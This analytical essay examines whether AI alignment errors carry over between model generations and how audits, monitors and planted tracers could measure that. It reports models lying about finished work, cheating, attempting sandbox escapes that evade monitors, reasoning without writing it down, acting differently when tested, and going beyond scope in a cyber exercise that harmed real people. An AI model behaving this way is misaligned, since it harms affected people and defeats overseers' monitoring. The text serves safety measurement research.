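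The decline is probably too large to come from a less sensitive monitor alone. EleutherAI gives the monitor's detection rate as about 84 per cent. If the monitor had that rate for o3, its rate for GPT-5.2 would have to be only 28 per cent to explain the whole decline. But people may also have used the two models for different tasks, and METR, which evaluates frontier models, has found that models cheat more often on difficult problems.

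Anthropic has a better-controlled series on lying. It used one judge to find training episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what the model had done. On tasks also used for the earliest models in the comparison, the judge found such contradictions in 0.59 per cent of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Rates for other recent models ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 per cent.

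This is good evidence of a real decline, since neither a new judge nor new tasks can explain it. It is weaker evidence about lying in general, because the judge flagged only clear-cut cases and the episodes came from training, where models learn from the same tasks. It also can't show whether later models inherited less dishonesty or developers removed more of it.

Attempts to break out of a sandbox fell and then levelled off. In the September audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tried to reach resources outside its sandbox about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5.

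Such a pattern can make inheritance look negligible. Suppose that the rates in three consecutive generations were 40, 4 and 4 per cent. The three-score estimator would give

R = (4 − 4)/(4 − 40) = 0

Taken literally, this means that successors inherit nothing and that each has a new error of 4 per cent. But the estimate includes the effect of developers' corrections. The three scores could be the same if successors would have inherited the entire fault but developers removed all of it.

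Three scores also can't show whether the last two models have reached a lasting minimum.

### Releases that got worse

Anthropic's cards show an overall trend towards better alignment, but not a steady one. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned release up to April "by a significant margin" (quoted in *Section 4a*), but judged the later Mythos 5 slightly worse. For each of five releases, the table gives Anthropic's main verdict and a result that went in another direction.

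| Release | Main verdict | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures | More likely to follow harmful system prompts |
| Mythos 5 | About level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview | Best result yet on an external test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data |
| Opus 5 | Best score to date on the audit | Silently used leaked answers more often than Mythos 5.1 |
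| Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5 on the audit | Made fewer false claims to have finished a task |
| Opus 5.5 | Broadly comparable to Opus 5 on standard safety tests | Refused malicious requests least often of the models tested as agents |

These reversals show that releases don't all keep a fixed fraction of their predecessors' faults, but they don't show that inherited error is growing. The choice of parent also matters, since Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 better than Sonnet 4.6 but less aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models. Some changes may also reflect a trade-off. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, which may be connected to its low refusal rate.

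Different tests of the same trait can also disagree. On the audit, Mythos 5.1 seemed somewhat more honest than its predecessors. But on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, it was less honest than any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced this to a greater willingness to follow system prompts that called for false claims the model considered fairly harmless, such as that the moon landing was faked. A slope based on the audit's honesty scores could have the opposite sign from one based on MASK.

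Outside tests have exposed more serious problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise, run by the UK AI Security Institute with internet access, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 11 to 35 per cent. In its review of the four earlier incidents, Anthropic says that its system cards had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, so the cards had identified the traits but not how serious they could become.

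Such incidents lead developers to correct later releases more strongly, so K isn't constant. Audit sensitivity may be changing too. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites figures from the newest card showing that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that its current ones are unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment. The more a model inherits from its predecessors, the more relevant their record is. But if those predecessors also inherited their behaviour from one another, their clean records are not independent evidence. The report also lists the possibility that models' tendencies change suddenly with scale, which would make past releases a poor guide.

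### Value profiles across model families

Release histories can also be compared on traits that developers weren't necessarily trying to correct. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models. They turned the answers into scores for ten basic human values, such as power, security and benevolence, and compared the scores with surveys of about 95,000 people.

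The researchers conclude that value profiles become more concentrated from one generation to the next. Their plots of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families appear to show this, especially from GPT-2 to GPT-5. But the plots compress ten dimensions into two, which can distort how spread out a profile looks. The table gives the researchers' measurements of spread for some of the models, where a lower spread means more consistent values.

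| Model | Spread | Distance from the average person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.079 | 0.764 |

GPT-5 has the widest spread of the four GPT models, so the GPT models don't show a steady consolidation. The two Qwen models have nearly the same spread, although the newer one is closer to the average person. Of the two Llama models that the researchers measured this way, Llama-3.2-3B has a slightly narrower spread than the older Llama-3-8B (0.067 against 0.075), but it is also a much smaller model, so the difference may not be due to its generation.

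In these profiles, models from the same family are similar distances from the average person. Including the smaller versions, all six GPT models are between 0.95 and 1.14 away, and all five Qwen models are between 0.70 and 0.91. Inheritance would produce this pattern, but so would a company reusing the same data and methods. The profiles also don't measure alignment error, because developers don't necessarily intend a narrow spread or a short distance from the average person.

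## Which quantities stay hidden, and what measurements would reveal them?

Longer release histories would average out some of the noise in these comparisons, but even a thousand releases would leave some questions open. For each of these questions, two different processes would produce the same scores, so researchers need another kind of measurement to tell the processes apart.

### Inheritance or correction?

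When developers correct what they measure, the scores depend on R − K, the retention slope minus developer correction. Take two companies whose models each have a new error of 0.04 per generation. At the first, R is 1.1 and K is 0.5. At the second, R is 0.6 and developers correct nothing. Both lineages follow

e(n+1) = 0.6 × e(n) + 0.04

and both settle at 0.10. Their scores would never tell them apart. But if correction stops, the first lineage gets steadily worse, while the second, which never had any, stays where it is.

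| Generations after correction stops | R = 1.1, K was 0.5 | R = 0.6, K was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A company could lose this correction unintentionally. Developers respond to the error they measure, so they correct less when their audit becomes less sensitive. With an audit sensitivity of *a*, the first lineage has a slope of 1.1 − 0.5 × a, which rises above 1 once the audit detects less than a fifth of the misbehaviour. Even above that threshold, a drop in sensitivity makes the scores understate the increase in true error. If sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.5, the true error eventually rises from 0.10 to 0.27, but the measured error rises only from 0.10 to 0.13.

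The intercept, b, can also hide correction, because some safety training is the same whatever the last audit found. If that training takes 0.03 off every successor's error, a measured b of 0.04 would be 0.07 without it. EleutherAI notes that its leakage estimate depends on its fix rate for a similar reason. The group writes in its parameter table that weaker suppression implies higher leakage, but its formula implies lower leakage. If developers suppressed 10 per cent of misbehaviour instead of 28, a leakage of 0.047 instead of 0.061 would explain today's uncooperative share.

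Researchers can solve this by deliberately varying the correction on research copies that the company never releases. For example, they could take two parents with errors of 0.10 and 0.20 and make successors of each, both with and without the usual correction. In the first company's pipeline, the uncorrected successors would score 0.15 and 0.26, a slope of 1.1. The corrected ones would score 0.10 and 0.16, a slope of 0.6. The difference between the slopes, 0.5, is K. If each slope came from a varied-teacher regression with a standard error of 0.07, the standard error of K would be about 0.10, easily small enough to distinguish a K of 0.5 from zero.

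Past changes in a company's safety work are a poor substitute for this experiment. Developers presumably work hardest on the models that worry them most, so stronger correction tends to coincide with worse starting errors. Choosing at random which copies to correct removes that link.

An uncorrected copy of a full frontier model would be expensive, and some of its faults might be dangerous. Randomising over faults instead of models would be cheaper. A company that knows of 20 minor faults could correct ten, chosen at random, and leave the others uncorrected for one generation. Comparing the two groups would give an estimate of the average effect of correction on minor faults. The estimate would probably be somewhat too small, since training against one fault often changes others.

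### An audit that gets weaker

A constant audit sensitivity leaves the slope intact, but a changing one does not. Suppose there is no new error, the true error grows by 5 per cent per generation, and the audit catches 10 per cent less of it each time. The measured error then changes by a factor of

1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945

in every generation, which looks like a decline of 5.5 per cent. If the true error starts at 5 per cent and the first audit catches half of it, the measured error falls from 2.5 to 1.4 per cent over ten generations, while the true error rises to 8.1 per cent. More releases would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong trend.

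Recent tests give some reason to expect such a loss. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this work that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, describes one in which researchers had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. For a still newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, the rate was 32 per cent. These rates combine skill at escaping with skill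 at avoiding the monitor. They also leave out refusals, which made up 64 per cent of Mythos 5.2's runs, so they don't show how often a model would try to escape on its own initiative.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. The falling deception rates from o3 to GPT-5.2 were measured with a monitor of this kind, so extending that series to newer models would mix changes in honesty with changes in what the models write down.

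### Do models behave differently when they suspect a test?

An audit could also become less sensitive because models recognise it. In one test behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the model behaved better as a result.

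A small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested has begun to affect how at least one model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two successive model releases a task that tempts models to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The table shows how often each model cheated.

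| Prompt | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 0.60 |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 0.13 |

Cheating therefore seems to have either fallen by two-fifths or almost disappeared, depending on one sentence in the prompt. This result is tentative, since it comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice chose that sentence because it seemed the most likely to reveal that it was a test.

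Audits can also underestimate alignment. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's objective changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective.

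Knowing how often a model is aware of being tested isn't enough to correct its score. cheema makes this criticism of Anthropic's figures, which show awareness in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, but not whether it made the models' choices better or worse. If awareness prevented all misbehaviour in those transcripts, and the models would otherwise have misbehaved as often there as in the rest, the audit would catch 57 per cent of Mythos 5.2's misbehaviour and 68 per cent of Opus 5's. Mythos 5.2's measured rate would then be 16 per cent lower than Opus 5's even if their true rates were equal. If awareness made the models behave worse, as it can when a model guesses the test's objective wrongly, the measured rates would be too high.

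According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after it attacked real people during a cybersecurity exercise, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated. Alignment error would have fallen under the first explanation, and audit sensitivity under the second.

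Discarding every transcript in which a model suspects a test would not solve the problem, because a stated belief that nothing is real may be an excuse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat the misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real.

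A better remedy is to measure the gap between audited and real misbehaviour for every release. Researchers could run each audit with and without a statement of its objective, and compare the results with matched decisions from real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. If the ratio of audited to real misbehaviour stayed constant, the slope would still be valid. Using several instruments also helps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployments and adversarial audits. A decline that appeared in all of them would be harder to attribute to a change in one.

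### A grid of old and new audits

EleutherAI proposes a more systematic remedy, which is to score both old and new models with both old and new audits. In its theory, the share of a model's misbehaviour that an audit detects is

m/(m + v)

where *m* is the strength of the monitoring methods when people built the audit and *v* is the stock of failures and evasions that make the model hard to monitor. (EleutherAI writes *e* for the second quantity.) Multiplying this share by the true rate of misbehaviour gives the score.

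The table shows what such a grid might look like. The three models have true misbehaviour rates of 6, 8 and 10 per cent and evasion stocks of 1, 3 and 9. The three audits have strengths of 1, 2 and 4.

| | Oldest audit | Middle audit | Newest audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Middle model | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Newest model | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.1% |

If each company card reported only the new model's score on the audit used at the time, the scores would be 3.0, 3.2 and 3.1 per cent, which looks flat. Any one audit applied to all three models shows a decline, but the true rate rises by two-thirds. A fixed audit gives the most misleading answer here, even though it seems the fairest comparison, because newer models are better at evading all three audits.

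The grid reveals that something is wrong, since every model's score rises with newer audits. But it doesn't reveal the true rates. Turning the formula upside down gives

1/score = 1/true rate + (v/true rate) × (1/m)

Nobody observes *m* directly. If an analyst adds the same constant to 1/m for every audit and subtracts that constant times v/true rate from each model's 1/true rate, all nine scores stay the same. The next table gives three sets of true rates that fit the grid perfectly.

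| Assumption | Oldest model | Middle model | Newest model | Share of newest model's misbehaviour that the newest audit catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest audit catches everything | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Rates used to make the grid | 6.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 31% |
| Audits are weaker still | 6.3% | 9.4% | 18.2% | 17% |

Misbehaviour could be falling by a third or nearly tripling. The same algebra works for a grid of any size, so adding models and audits alone can't determine which. Under this formula, the newest audit's scores are only a lower bound on the true rates.

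The bound becomes an estimate when audits stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model. But the audits may have stopped because they found nearly everything or because auditing stopped improving. EleutherAI therefore also requires that, in newer systems, new audits keep finding misbehaviour that older audits missed. In the formula, these additional findings show that *m* has increased. If the old model's score stays the same while *m* increases, its *v* must be close to zero, and the score is the true rate.

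In practice the old model's score would probably rise a little. If it rose by 1 per cent of its previous value, the latest score would still be about 1 per cent too low with a new audit twice as strong as the last one, but about 11 per cent too low with one only a tenth stronger. So researchers need an independent estimate of how much their methods have improved. EleutherAI predicts that scores on old models will eventually level off, but they are still rising.

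The lower bound depends on the audits not flagging innocent behaviour. A score can exceed the true rate if newer judges are simply stricter, or if models act worse in evaluations than in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen found. Reviewers would have to check a sample of flagged transcripts from each cell of the grid.

The grid also needs preparation years ahead. EleutherAI recommends that companies save model weights, audits and a representative sample of the work their models did in AI development. Otherwise, newer audits may test an old model in settings it never worked in. The settings it did work in are difficult to save when agents search the web, because the pages change. Because the answers come late, one suggestion is to use older, better-understood models for AI development, so that developers have good estimates for the systems that shape the next generation.

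### Errors that nobody measures

All of this concerns misbehaviour that at least some audit looks for. Now suppose that alignment error has two independent parts. The measured part follows 0.8 × e(n) + 0.02 and has settled at 0.10. The unmeasured part starts at 0.001 and grows by 30 per cent per generation, reaching 0.014 after ten generations and 0.19 after twenty, while the measured score stays at 0.10. A perfect estimate of the measured part's slope would still be 0.8, and we could learn nothing from it about the part that grows.

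If the hidden error feeds into the measured error, measurements can reveal it, though perhaps too late. Suppose a tenth of the hidden error is added to the measured error of the next generation. After ten generations, the measured error is only 0.003 above its usual level, less than a third of the standard error of an audit with 1,000 prompts. After twenty generations, it is 0.038 above that level, but the hidden error is already larger than the measured one.

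*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) shows a similar effect in a population of simulated models. Each model holds a set of abstract "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, its effect on an alignment test and its true value to the world. Models with better test scores leave more copies. Eicher varied the correlation between the two numbers, with 50 runs for each setting. The final test scores barely changed across settings, averaging between 0.39 and 0.43. But the average true value went from −0.03 with no correlation to 0.40 with a perfect one, and the share of beliefs that passed the test but did harm fell from 35 per cent to zero.

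In another version, one cluster of beliefs was harmful but did well on the test. When it supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs at the start, harmful beliefs that passed the test made up 32 per cent at the end. Selecting harder for test scores made little difference to the final true value in either version. The simulation uses numbers rather than language models, so its percentages don't apply to language models. But in both cases, a good score, even one that persists for many generations, can't show how well the test tracks what its designers care about.

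Real models show hints of this. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But Fable seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus. Some of Fable's solutions looked honest at first because it gave a false account of the numbers in its own code.

Even a complete total can mislead if it combines faults that persist for different lengths of time. EleutherAI acknowledges this problem with its single pool of uncooperative labour. Suppose half of an initial error of 0.10 has a retention slope of 0.5 and half has a slope of 1.1, with no new error. The total falls to 0.080, 0.073 and 0.0728 over the first three generations, then rises to 0.13 by the tenth. An analyst who stopped after two generations would see only improvement. Measuring the two kinds of fault separately would reveal the growth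 immediately, provided someone knew how to tell them apart.

Planted traits could help estimate how many faults a model has, including ones nobody has thought to look for. One team would train harmless traits, or tracers, into the model, such as a liking for an obscure word or an odd habit in code comments. A second team would then audit the model without knowing what to look for. If the auditors found 14 of 20 tracers, their sensitivity would be 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 46 to 88 per cent. If they also found 35 unplanted faults, the model would have about 50 in all, and plausibly between 40 and 77. This estimate assumes the unplanted faults are as easy to find as the tracers, which is optimistic if some involve deliberate concealment. The tracers should therefore include some that appear only in rare situations.

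One good measurement of this kind would also determine the true rates behind the audit grid, because the grid leaves only one number undetermined. It would be best to plant the tracers in the newest model. The three sets of true rates imply that the newest audit catches 100, 31 or 17 per cent of that model's misbehaviour. For the oldest model, they imply 100, 80 or 76 per cent, and telling these apart would take far more tracers.

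Tracers can also separate inheritance from correction. If the developers who prepare the next release don't know about a tracer, they can't target it, so K is zero apart from the effects of their general filters. The base model would normally lack the planted habit, so b is also close to zero. A tracer that appears in 40 per cent of suitable answers from the parent and 30 per cent from the successor would then have a retention slope of about 0.75. Several tracers at different strengths would show whether the relationship is a straight line. Because researchers know what they planted, they can detect it in outputs, or with activation probes if they still have the teacher.

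A company could run this experiment inside its ordinary releases at little cost, though it would have to be confident that the tracers were harmless. The main weakness is that a liking for an obscure word may not pass between models the way dishonesty does. The experiments with Gemini and other models found large differences between traits, so tracers can provide a range of plausible slopes but not the slope of a particular fault that arose naturally.

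Researchers can also audit a model with tests built after it was finished. Nobody can have trained or selected the model to pass those tests, although it might still recognise that it is being tested. If researchers keep finding new categories of misbehaviour in old models, the old totals were incomplete. They can also learn in hindsight which faults mattered. EleutherAI suggests using saved development work to judge whether a model's misbehaviour influenced its successors.

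### The edge of a basin

Scores from well-behaved models can't locate the edge of a basin of attraction, the error level above which a lineage gets worse instead of recovering. Consider two possible maps from parent to successor. In both, the successor's error is 0.8 × e + 0.01 when the parent's error is at most 0.10, so well-behaved lineages settle at 0.05. In the first map the same line continues. In the second, it bends upwards at 0.10 and becomes

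e(n+1) = 0.09 + 1.5 × (e(n) − 0.10)

The edge is then at 0.12. A lineage that starts at 0.13 recovers to 0.076 in five generations under the first map but worsens to 0.196 under the second. Lineages that stay below 0.10 provide no evidence about which map is right.

Waiting for a lineage to cross the edge by chance isn't practical. If each generation adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lineage's error will vary around 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.017, and will exceed 0.10 about once in 740 generations. If a commercial lineage did cross the edge, its developers would learn where it was by watching the models get worse.

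Research lineages can start on both sides of the threshold error above which lineages no longer recover. Researchers would make parents with errors of, say, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 and see which lineages improve. If the one at 0.10 recovers and the one at 0.20 doesn't, the next would start at 0.15. Each further start halves the remaining range.

Near the edge, errors barely change in a single generation. Under the second map, a parent at 0.13 has a successor at 0.135. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 36,000 prompts per model, even if retraining added no noise. Following the lineage for five generations is more sensible, because by then the two maps' predictions differ by 0.12.

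In Konig and colleagues' experiments, even the least safe teachers produced students safer than themselves. This is evidence against the basin having a nearby edge for that trait in that kind of distillation, but the teachers only answered harmless prompts. The basin hypothesis is about models that do alignment research, and a misaligned parent could do more damage if it also chose the training data, wrote the tests and judged the results. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to give those jobs to the parent models in an experimental lineage and keep any bad work from affecting anything outside the experiment.

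The edge may not be a single number either. If two parents both have an error of 0.15, one could make mostly careless mistakes and the other mostly dishonest ones, and only the dishonest parent might corrupt its successor's tests. Starting points should therefore vary in both the kind and the amount of error.

### More capable models

A retention slope measured today may not hold for the next, more capable model. EleutherAI assumes constant leakage, partly out of a general preference for constant rates, and lists this assumption among its model's limitations. It also argues that leakage may rise because more capable systems will pursue broader goals, which conflict with more of the constraints on their behaviour. For example, an agent told to increase its company's market share has more reason to cut corners than one that only has to do well on a benchmark. Anthropic's risk report allows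 for sudden changes with scale, and for the possibility that awareness of evaluations is more common than the company believes.

Running the research lineages at several model sizes would replace part of this assumption with data. Suppose that models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights have slopes of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.07. A straight line fitted to these slopes against the logarithm of model size predicts a slope of 1 at 10 trillion weights. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.70 to 1.30, which is wide enough to allow either rapid recovery or rapid growth, and it assumes that the trend stays linear up to that size.

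A sudden change would not show up in it. Someone who tested Abdel Sadek and colleagues' self-distillation on only the smallest Qwen3 model would have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

The largest research model should therefore be as close as possible to the next release, and researchers should publish a forecast for that release before they test it. If forecasts from smaller models keep coming true, extrapolating one more step is reasonable. Some extrapolation will always be necessary because nobody has built the model that matters most yet. Size is also only part of capability. Two models with the same number of weights can differ in training, tools and how much AI development they do unsupervised, and the slope could depend on any of these.

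### What observed misbehaviour can still tell us

EleutherAI tested whether the observed rate of misbehaviour can distinguish good futures from bad ones when so much else is hidden. It drew uncertain parameters at random, simulated hundreds of futures, and counted a future as good if the uncooperative share of AI labour ended below 10 per cent. For every good future in the sample, there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good one's rate indefinitely.

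But a good outcome was more likely when observed misbehaviour was low. Overall, 35 per cent of the simulated futures ended well. EleutherAI then compared futures by the misbehaviour observed at the point where AI contributes as much as people do to building AI. Where it was no higher than today, 60 per cent ended well, compared with 29 per cent of the others. At the point where AI contributes five times as much as people, the figures were 79 and 22 per cent.

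The signal remains detectable because uncooperative systems have to do some work before they can produce new methods of evasion, and at first those methods add little to the difficulty that growing complexity already causes. In EleutherAI's central case, leakage alone can't push the uncooperative share above about 5 per cent, so a bad outcome requires misbehaviour to reproduce itself. That usually bends the observed trend upwards.

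Going by the percentages, only about a fifth of the simulated futures gave the reassuring reading at the earlier point, and even among the good futures, about two-thirds gave the worrying one. A rise in observed misbehaviour would therefore be weak evidence of a bad outcome, and a company that treated it as proof would often be wrong. The reassuring reading was about 2.8 times as common in good futures as in bad ones. Someone who initially thought a good outcome was 70 per cent likely, rather than 35, would raise that estimate to about 87 per cent after seeing the reassuring reading.

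These figures depend on all of the model's assumptions. When EleutherAI let self-propagation and leakage fluctuate over time, the share of good outcomes fell from 35 per cent to between 20 and 29 per cent, depending on the size and kind of fluctuation. Brief periods that favour uncooperative systems can do lasting damage, but safety doesn't last if conditions favour cooperative systems only briefly.

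Two percentage points is also a wide margin when today's observed rate is about 2.5 per cent. An audit of 10,000 tasks would measure that rate with a standard error of 0.16 points, which should be enough to distinguish some of the paired trajectories if the audit's sensitivity is known. If it is unknown, that precision won't help, because the observed rate can change when behaviour doesn't. If the true rate is 5 per cent, for example, a fall in sensitivity from 50 to 30 per cent lowers the observed rate from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent.

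EleutherAI gives a more extreme example in which monitors catch only 7 per cent of misbehaviour. An observed rate of about 2.5 per cent could then mean a true rate of nearly 40 per cent. The group thinks monitors this poor are implausible today, and uses the example to compare smooth and sudden deterioration. A sudden jump in misbehaviour produces a visible hump in the observed rate because the new systems haven't yet learned to evade the monitors. Smooth deterioration produces no obvious warning, although both futures end with uncooperative systems in almost complete control.
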